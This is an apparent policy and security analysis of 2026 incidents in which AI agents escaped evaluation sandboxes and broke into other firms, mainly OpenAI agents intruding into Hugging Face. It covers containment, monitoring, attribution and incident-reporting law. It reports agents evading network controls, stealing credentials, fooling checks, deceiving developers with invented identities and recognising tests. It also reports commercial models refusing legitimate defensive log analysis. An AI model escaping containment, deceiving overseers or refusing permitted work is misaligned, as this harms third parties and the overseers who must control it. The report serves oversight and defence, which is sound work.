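Competition is the premise with the most evidence. The distillation campaigns show that companies trying to catch up will break a rival's rules on a huge scale. Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off OpenAI over its use of Claude suggests that the problem isn't limited to Chinese companies, although OpenAI said it was doing ordinary benchmarking. But there is no evidence that competition has led a developer to go from breaking terms of service to breaking into networks.

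The evidence for state backing is mixed. The US agencies say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, but that doesn't mean it gave support. Reuters found general encouragement but no instructions to copy American models. In Ding's case, prosecutors have so far failed to prove a connection with the Chinese state. An intelligence service could also use its own agents to break into an American company and give the results to a developer in its own country. The state's intrusion would be deliberate, but the developer would have done no spying and might never have asked for it.

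The newest reason is that a developer now has a believable excuse. Before July 2026, a company whose software turned up inside a rival's network would have struggled to explain it. Now it can say that an agent left its test environment, which does happen. Hugging Face's chief executive accepted within days that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Live Science said of the 2025 espionage case that responsibility becomes less clear when an AI model coordinates an attack. Anthropic says the skill behind an attack no longer reliably shows who carried it out.

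Nobody has shown that a company has used this excuse dishonestly or planned to, so this premise rests on reasoning alone. A dishonest company might also struggle to make the excuse believable. Outsiders believed OpenAI largely because what the agents took fitted the test they were on, and because METR and Redwood Research could read what the agents had written during it. A developer that had ordered a break-in would have to refuse such an investigation, which would look suspicious, or doctor the records, which might be feasible because the investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. But it would be hard to explain why an agent on a hacking test had copied a rival's weights or product plans, and even harder to explain a second accident at the same company.

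The excuse would work better for a developer that never gave an order. It could run capable hacking agents in a poorly secured sandbox, avoid checking too closely where they went, and keep any useful material they brought back. There would be no instruction for an employee to leak or an investigator to find. The intrusion would count as deliberate only if somebody at the company knew about it and let it continue, so the company would have a reason not to find out.

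Nothing public suggests that OpenAI spied on a rival on purpose. Its agents disrupted the company's own research and took over part of its cloud, which is a lot of damage to accept for some test material and four code repositories. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer had been careless on purpose.

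## How well AI developers are defended

An agent that breaks into another company by accident has to get past the same defences as one sent deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the latest measure of how well agents can do this on 1 December 2026. It reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated network in every run that finished. No developer appears to have published a comparable test of its own network, so outsiders have to judge the defences from safety frameworks, a few reviews and the failures of 2026.

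### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. A model starts on one machine and must reach a goal through many steps without human help. One of the older ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route that AISI built into it. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the route, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April. A newer version that AISI tested later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

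Zero Energy, the range in the December results, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, administrators have a dedicated machine, and software on the computers looks for signs of attack. The model had to gain administrator control of the research part. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that this time it planted no attack route.

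| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A model that succeeds in all twelve runs probably has a true success rate above about 78%, even though twelve is a small sample. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time. It said it had not previously seen models in its ranges do original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

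GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is only partly reassuring, because agents running on Sol had reached Hugging Face's production systems in July with help from other agents. A model that can't take over a hardened network alone may still do damage as part of a large group, or on a network that is easier to break into.

A second test used real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the "easy" challenges, 30% of the "medium" ones and 39% of the "hard" ones. Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, so Irregular's labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

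### How a range differs from a live network

Several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody monitored the network or responded to alarms, so the models didn't need to avoid detection. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work properly in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no logins. AISI says this was close to starting with a foothold in the network.

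In other ways the range was harder. It had no staff to trick, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't search for leaked passwords, which is how the July agents got their first Hugging Face logins. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

The lack of defenders is the most serious gap, because the result doesn't show whether Astra could take over a network unnoticed. But real defenders can miss an intrusion, as two of the organisations that Claude broke into did. The accidental foothold also matters less for a developer's own agents, which start inside the developer's network.

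### RAND's yardstick for model weights

The usual scale for a developer's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Each of the scale's five levels describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attacker the company should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
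|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

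RAND's scale is based on the assumption that a better attack needs more people, time and money, but agents weaken that assumption. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, well within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur. The comparison makes amateurs look more capable than they are, because they can't normally get Astra without its safeguards and the $168 doesn't include the cost of training it. Still, a company that had good reason to rate itself SL2 in 2024 may no longer meet that level, even if its defences are unchanged.

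The levels also leave out training methods, which a rival might want too. These are harder to protect than weights, which are files a company can keep in a few guarded places, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal training methods and proposes a matching set of five security levels.

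### What developers disclose

No developer seems to have published an independently checked RAND security level for itself. In *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said this information is "not publicly stated anywhere" and that model weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops. The top level, SL5, remains a goal, and the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for AI data centres, appeared only in 2026.

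The companies' own frameworks mostly describe what they intend to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard, ASL-3, meant to protect model weights from criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and most insiders, but not from the most sophisticated state attackers. It resembles SL3 and on paper covers attacks by a rival developer, but Anthropic set it before anyone had seen hundreds of agents attack a company together. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND-style security levels for models that reach certain capabilities, but those recommendations don't show what security Google has in place.

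OpenAI ties its safeguards to its Preparedness Framework, which ranks how dangerous a model's abilities are. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave a model its top rating for hacking, "Critical", for the first time. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI had already announced tighter controls for Astra, including encryption and better protection of its weights. Outsiders can't tell from a list of controls which attackers they would stop.

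The most useful outside assessment of 2026 is of Anthropic, and covers its models' behaviour more than theft. In its risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed this claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

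METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This doubt is serious because a developer that can't rely on its models' limits or their training needs monitoring to catch what goes wrong. It is also a reason to be careful with every company's description of its own defences, since few outsiders see the examples a company leaves out.

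### OpenAI's shared point of failure

In its July tests, OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, blocked direct internet access and used software to monitor for suspicious network activity. But these barriers depended too much on one another. Nearly all the routes out went through Artifactory, the store that supplied the agents with software packages.

On 9 July, an agent tried to go online from the virtual machine around its sandbox, which it already fully controlled. OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which had its own connection.

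If two barriers each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, an agent gets past both about one time in 10,000. But the second barrier adds almost nothing if both rely on the same software and that software fails. OpenAI now says that every security objective needs several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, because "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust."

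Staff were also a weak defense. They let the tests continue after the June alert, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand why the message board mattered.

### Why research systems are harder to protect

Customers get a developer's model with filters and fixed instructions, and a second model may check risky actions before they happen. Security staff can test this setup thoroughly because it is much the same for every customer.

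Researchers often work without those protections, and their experiments need different kinds of access. OpenAI's network rules varied by experiment. Some experiments had limited web access, while others were supposed to have none. Training runs were also too large for the company to make sure every task worked as intended.

Developers also have less reason to see research as dangerous, because no customer is involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on agents that staff used for internal work and on its main training runs, which it considered the highest risks. That monitoring did not cover the July tests.

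Companies usually design network security to keep attackers out, but AI developers also have to contain their own agents. A cyber evaluation puts a capable attacker on the developer's network, often with its filters off, and gives it a reason to break into systems. If the sandbox fails, the agent may ignore the developer's systems and attack a company that had no part in the test and didn't know it was happening. That company then bears much of the harm when the developer spends too little on its sandbox.

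Commercial pressure isn't the only cause. AISI, a government body, paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents targeted real people over the summer. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, and could resume most of its work.

### The Mythos access in April

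The other revealing failure of 2026 happened in April, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. A few members of a private online forum started using it the day the release was announced, and they didn't need a sophisticated agent to get access.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model by combining this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up. They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity work, reportedly to avoid detection, and claimed the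 group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

Jungco (2026) noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the group belonged to a community that hunts for unreleased models. The group seems to have been driven by curiosity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of activity beyond the vendor's environment or of any effect on its own systems.

Nobody has suggested that the group copied the weights, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic fell short on RAND's scale. The group could only use the model, as a customer would, but that access would be useful to a rival that wanted to test an unreleased model or train its own on the answers. Anthropic later reported no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview, which is a little less reassuring given that a handful of hobbyists gained access on the first day.

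The case also shows that strengthening only the developer's own network gives limited protection. Contractors and evaluators need access to do their jobs, but a developer has less control over their staff and computers than over its own. Developers also had less control over Irregular's test environments, which were the source of several of the summer's accidental intrusions.

### Changes since July

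OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym from running, cutting off outgoing network access from its research sandboxes and then removing Artifactory from them. By 23 July it had reported that the research models involved were shut down, and it had locked away their weights, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many experiments with Astra and other cyber-related work were still waiting for safer environments in mid-August. Because these delays slowed OpenAI's own work, they are better evidence of effort than a promise would be.

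OpenAI's lasting changes fall into two groups, the first of which is stronger containment. The company now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. It bars these workloads from reaching the internet, whether directly or through shared services. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and using its own models to attack its defences to find weaknesses.

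The second is monitoring, which OpenAI now requires for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

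An attack by agents can progress a lot in an hour. On 11 July, the agents had Hugging Face's internal credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first agent got into its servers. But the first command on those servers came 11 hours later, so a response within an hour could have prevented most of the damage.

Anthropic's main public steps have been searching transcripts and giving METR access. These are good for finding failures and letting outsiders check the company's account, but they don't in themselves keep an agent inside a sandbox.

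### Whether the changes work

OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring probably would have caught something, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested it after learning what the attack looked like. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody did. The new rule that staff must stop the work when in doubt directly addresses that problem, but no public case has tested it yet.

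The evidence on whether the models themselves have improved is contradictory. OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and surrounded them with decoy systems that a cheating model might attack. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks in simulation, and Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

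AISI, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 in simulated hacking tests. Among other things, it invented identities to deceive software developers, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block this behavior.

Both results could be right. OpenAI's test closely resembled the July incident, and OpenAI had been training its models against that sort of behaviour. AISI's scenarios instead involved tricking people who maintain shared software. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of cheating without learning the general rule. It may also have recognised some of the tests as tests, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges in its own results. In either case, a perfect score on decoys would be a poor reason for a developer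 to relax the sandbox.

The best sign of progress at Anthropic is that its newer models misbehaved severely much less often than Mythos 5 in simulated exercises. Their rate was still roughly 30%, which would be alarming outside a simulation. Monitoring would have to catch the remaining misbehavior, so METR's doubts about the company's monitoring are important.

Good evidence would be a long period of testing with capable agents, an outside check of the logs, and no intrusions. Only a few months have passed, and the possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange in September came after OpenAI began its new monitoring.

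### Attackers, defenders and who gets the best models

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman argues that AI could end up helping defenders more than attackers, because both can use the same models to find flaws, but defenders can also fix them for good. Models may also learn to write much safer code, and even to prove mathematically that a program is secure. In a small test, Brockman had GPT-5.6 Sol check a personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, though many probably weren't exploitable on their own. OpenAI sells the tools Brockman recommends, but AISI has better evidence for part of the argument. It reports that a model found a five-step way for an ordinary user of a cloud system to reach other people's work, for under £150. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

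Software makers are fixing more flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a speech that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This fits a warning that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gave two months earlier in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can run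 an agent and accept that it will break things, while a defender has to keep the company running during any changes. A patch also protects nobody until someone installs it. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that the balance of risk had changed.

For now, Chismon's argument about ordinary organisations is more convincing than Brockman's. Brockman may still be right in the long run, if safer code replaces the old code faster than attackers can exploit it.

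Unlike most companies, frontier developers have money, skilled staff and the newest models. OpenAI already has AI sort nearly all its security alerts before a person sees them. Criminals mostly have to wait for openly available models to catch up. In AISI's tests, the best of these were about four months behind the leading models on short hacking tasks and about seven months behind on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. A developer can use that lead to find its own weaknesses first. AISI cautions that these results don't predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

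Defenders lose that lead when the attacker is another frontier developer's agent. Developers test models before release and with the filters off, so the attacking model may be as good as anything the defender has, or better. A research model that Hugging Face could not have used for its own defence did most of the damage in July. Smaller AI companies are in an even worse position, because they hold valuable material but lack frontier models.

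OpenAI, by contrast, had the attacking models all along, so it could have used them to look for weaknesses in Artifactory before connecting the software to the sandboxes.

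## Detecting an intrusion, tracing it and telling those affected

OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until nine days after the break-in began, and it needed Hugging Face's help to find out. Its staff had already investigated the agents twice without realising where they were heading.

### Two warnings before the attack

On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a scan of the company's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were using Artifactory, the internal software store, as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

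On 5 July, after Artifactory stopped working, responders found that agents had taken it over. They rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. This was a reasonable response to a software flaw, but it did not address why the agents had exploited the flaw. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can take several specialist teams. That may be true of the message board, but an administrator-level takeover of an internal server is a very conventional security incident. OpenAI is now drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between separate runs and attempts to get round another company's security. It also plans to decide in advance who can stop a run and who arranges for affected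 companies to be told.

The public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff understood in June, and no outsider has checked it. Redwood Research notes that its study with METR did not cover OpenAI's investigation process.

### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its first notice, it uses language models to sort through its security records, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. It shut the agents out on Monday 13 July, about two and a half days after they first got in. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

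Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had also reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. It concerned new activity on OpenAI's systems, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 stored secrets and broke out of their container onto the host machine.

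During the cleanup, OpenAI staff examined files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

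In that announcement, OpenAI said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate for the activity on its own network, but the discovery took a lot of luck. The alert came from a later episode that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents in that episode had not triggered the alert on 19 July, or if the earlier agents had deleted their files, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

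### Attribution with and without the source's help

Besides the two credentials, Hugging Face's records contained the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the same outside storage account appeared in both investigations. Any one of these matches could have been misleading, since an attacker can plant a clue or work through somebody else's hacked machine, but together they left little doubt.

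Without OpenAI's cooperation, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, though it is unclear whether the company knew whose server it was before 20 July. Much of the other evidence pointed to other people, because the agents had worked from a Modal customer's application and stored files in a stranger's account. Police could have asked Modal and the account's provider for records, and might eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI.

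They would then have had to establish whether OpenAI was the attacker or another victim whose machines the attacker had used, which would have been hard without OpenAI's logs. Showing whether anyone had ordered the attack would have been even harder, because the best evidence that nobody did is what the agents wrote while they worked, and only OpenAI held those transcripts.

A victim also has to notice an intrusion before it can trace it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, so there was no second investigation to compare with Anthropic's. They learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic searched its own records. Hugging Face may have noticed its intrusion more easily because hundreds of agents were taking thousands of actions on its systems, whereas a single careful agent would leave much less evidence.

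### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests. Forlini reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. No provider's filter could block the analysis, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed on Hugging Face's systems throughout it. The company says it took hours instead of the usual days.

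Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that restrictions like these may be making people less safe, because attackers can use unrestricted models while defenders can't get help from the best ones. Fable refused to proofread his article about the incident.

Hugging Face's experience supports this, but it doesn't show that providers should drop the safeguards, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing for that. A filter can't easily distinguish a responder from an attacker who claims to be one, as the September 2025 attack through Claude Code showed. The better solution is for providers to verify defenders' identities before the defenders need help.

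OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme does roughly this. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. This appears to be the only change a provider has announced in direct response. But approval after an attack comes too late for the first analysis, and the programme doesn't change what Anthropic's models will refuse.

Hugging Face advises companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before anything goes wrong. Another reason to do this is that access to a model run by someone else can be suspended. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Fable for all its customers in June, and access returned only on 1 July. If the attack had come two weeks earlier, Hugging Face couldn't have tried Fable at all.

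### Who has to be told

Several laws and codes require companies to report serious incidents, but none of the AI rules below requires a developer to notify the company whose systems its agents broke into.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Main trigger | Deadline | July case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Injury, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Below the threshold, according to the state |
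| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the state | Close to California's | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| EU code of practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Arguably covered |
| EU data protection law | Holder of the personal data to a regulator | A breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Depends on what data the agents read |

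SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them require death or bodily injury, caused by the theft or misuse of a model's weights or by a loss of control over a model. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk". Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that this can include a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, as the July intrusion was. But the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Nobody was hurt in July, and nothing suggests damage on that scale.

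The remaining kind, which is the closest fit, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents got round its controls, and some tried to fool its automated checks. But they were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could argue over whether it was designed to provoke that behaviour. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

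The deadline would have been a problem even if the law had applied. The 15 days run from the developer's discovery of the incident (Mayer Brown, 2025), so the period may never begin for a developer that doesn't look for incidents. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as reportable, its report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the changes would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This is a better test than injury or a billion dollars in damage.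 It would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably several of the Claude intrusions. It would not cover the takeover of Artifactory in June, because OpenAI was running that software itself.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm followed. Under that bill, OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that it didn't have to report the July incident.

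AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with such laws. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version with a broad definition like SB 1047's, but the final act largely follows California's law. A repeat of the July attack would therefore probably fall below its threshold too.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering the July case. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents even when no one is killed or injured. If the deadline is counted from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement, a first report would have been due on 25 July.

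However, the code is meant for models that a company puts on the EU market. Only one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released to the public, and it played the smaller part. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention a notice to the AI Office, but such notices are not normally public.

Breach-notification laws put the duty to notify on whoever holds the data, so in July it fell on the victim, Hugging Face. Under EU law, a company that decides how personal data is used must tell a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. US state laws mostly apply when somebody obtains particular kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a bank account number. Hugging Face said it would contact affected parties as required. Its duty to notify them depends on whether the five customer datasets and the search records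 contained the kinds of personal data these laws protect. The laws usually don't cover source code and test answers, although these may be what an AI company most wants to keep secret.

Reports to governments are useful even when they come too late to help the victim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that they give governments evidence for better rules. It also says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The July incident is a good example, because the state learned about it from a company that SB 53 did not require to report it.

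### The AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the attack on Hugging Face as a reason. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.

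The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a covered incident to include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control also count, even if they cause no harm. The July attack could easily count as a loss of control, since the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers.

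This is probably right. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled when the agents got out. A court could decide that the exemption ended at that point, or that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", a phrase the bill leaves undefined.

The sponsors may not have foreseen the problem. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. Some exemption makes sense, because testers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown or hide what they are doing, and having to report every success would discourage the tests. The simplest fix would be to end the exemption as soon as a model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test.

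On 6 August, after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, Rep. Ted Lieu said that Congress needed to get the AI kill switch bill "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). All the cases known by then had happened during tests.

### What companies already tell one another

The law doesn't make developers warn their agents' victims, but AI companies could sign a mutual disclosure agreement, each promising to tell the others if its agents got into their systems. No AI companies appear to have published such an agreement, though some existing arrangements are similar.

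The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. An intrusion by a member's agents could fall into those categories, but Hugging Face was not a member at the time of the announcement, and neither were most of the other organisations that agents are known to have attacked.

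Security researchers also practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which somebody who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to issue a fix before publishing. OpenAI did this when it told JFrog about the flaws in Artifactory. The practice works well for flaws in products, but it gives a developer no procedure for telling another company that an agent has already used a flaw to get in.

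METR's proposal goes further on investigation than on warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

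A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with the law requiring it if companies won't offer it.

### Terms of a workable agreement

The July timeline suggests what an agreement would have to specify. Access without permission should trigger the agreement, even if it causes no damage. So should the discovery that agents hold another company's working credentials, because that is an early sign of an attack and the victim can act on it.

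The deadline for reporting such a discovery would have to be very short. Agents posted 14 Hugging Face logins on their message board at 09:41 on 10 July and first got internal data from Hugging Face's server at 04:38 the next morning, 19 hours later, so a 24-hour deadline would have been too long. Cancelling the logins in time might have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI had seen no agent succeed in opening an account of its own. A notice within a few hours, and a fuller report within a week or two, seems about right.

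Even a requirement to report intrusions immediately doesn't help if nobody is looking for them. The logins were on OpenAI's own server, but no one at the company was reading the board. An agreement would therefore have to require developers to monitor their agents and, after an incident, to search old records, as Anthropic did.

Each company should also name a security contact whom the others can reach at any hour. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July, three days before they understood that they had the same problem. If their security teams had compared a short list of server names and accounts that day, they might have discovered this from OpenAI's server name. OpenAI could then have stopped the tests before agents took over part of its cloud on 19 July.

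Both sides would have to keep their logs, and the developer would also have to keep the agents' transcripts and the model in a form that investigators can run. OpenAI restricted access to its research model so tightly that METR and Redwood Research couldn't test it. The companies should also agree on what happens to stolen material. A victim that competes with the developer would not want the developer to keep copies of its private source code, even as evidence. An outside investigator could hold the only copy.

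The companies should choose that investigator and settle the terms before an intrusion happens. Otherwise the company under investigation can set the terms afterwards, as OpenAI did in July. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so the victim and the public would need a shorter first report with the basic facts.

### Objections to disclosure

The first notice needn't reveal secrets that developers may want to protect, such as the existence of an unreleased model. To make the connection in July, Hugging Face needed to know which credentials OpenAI had found, but not which model had stolen them. California already exempts SB 53 incident reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, and the Kill Switch Act would do the same for non-public information. This confidentiality means that other possible victims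 learn less.

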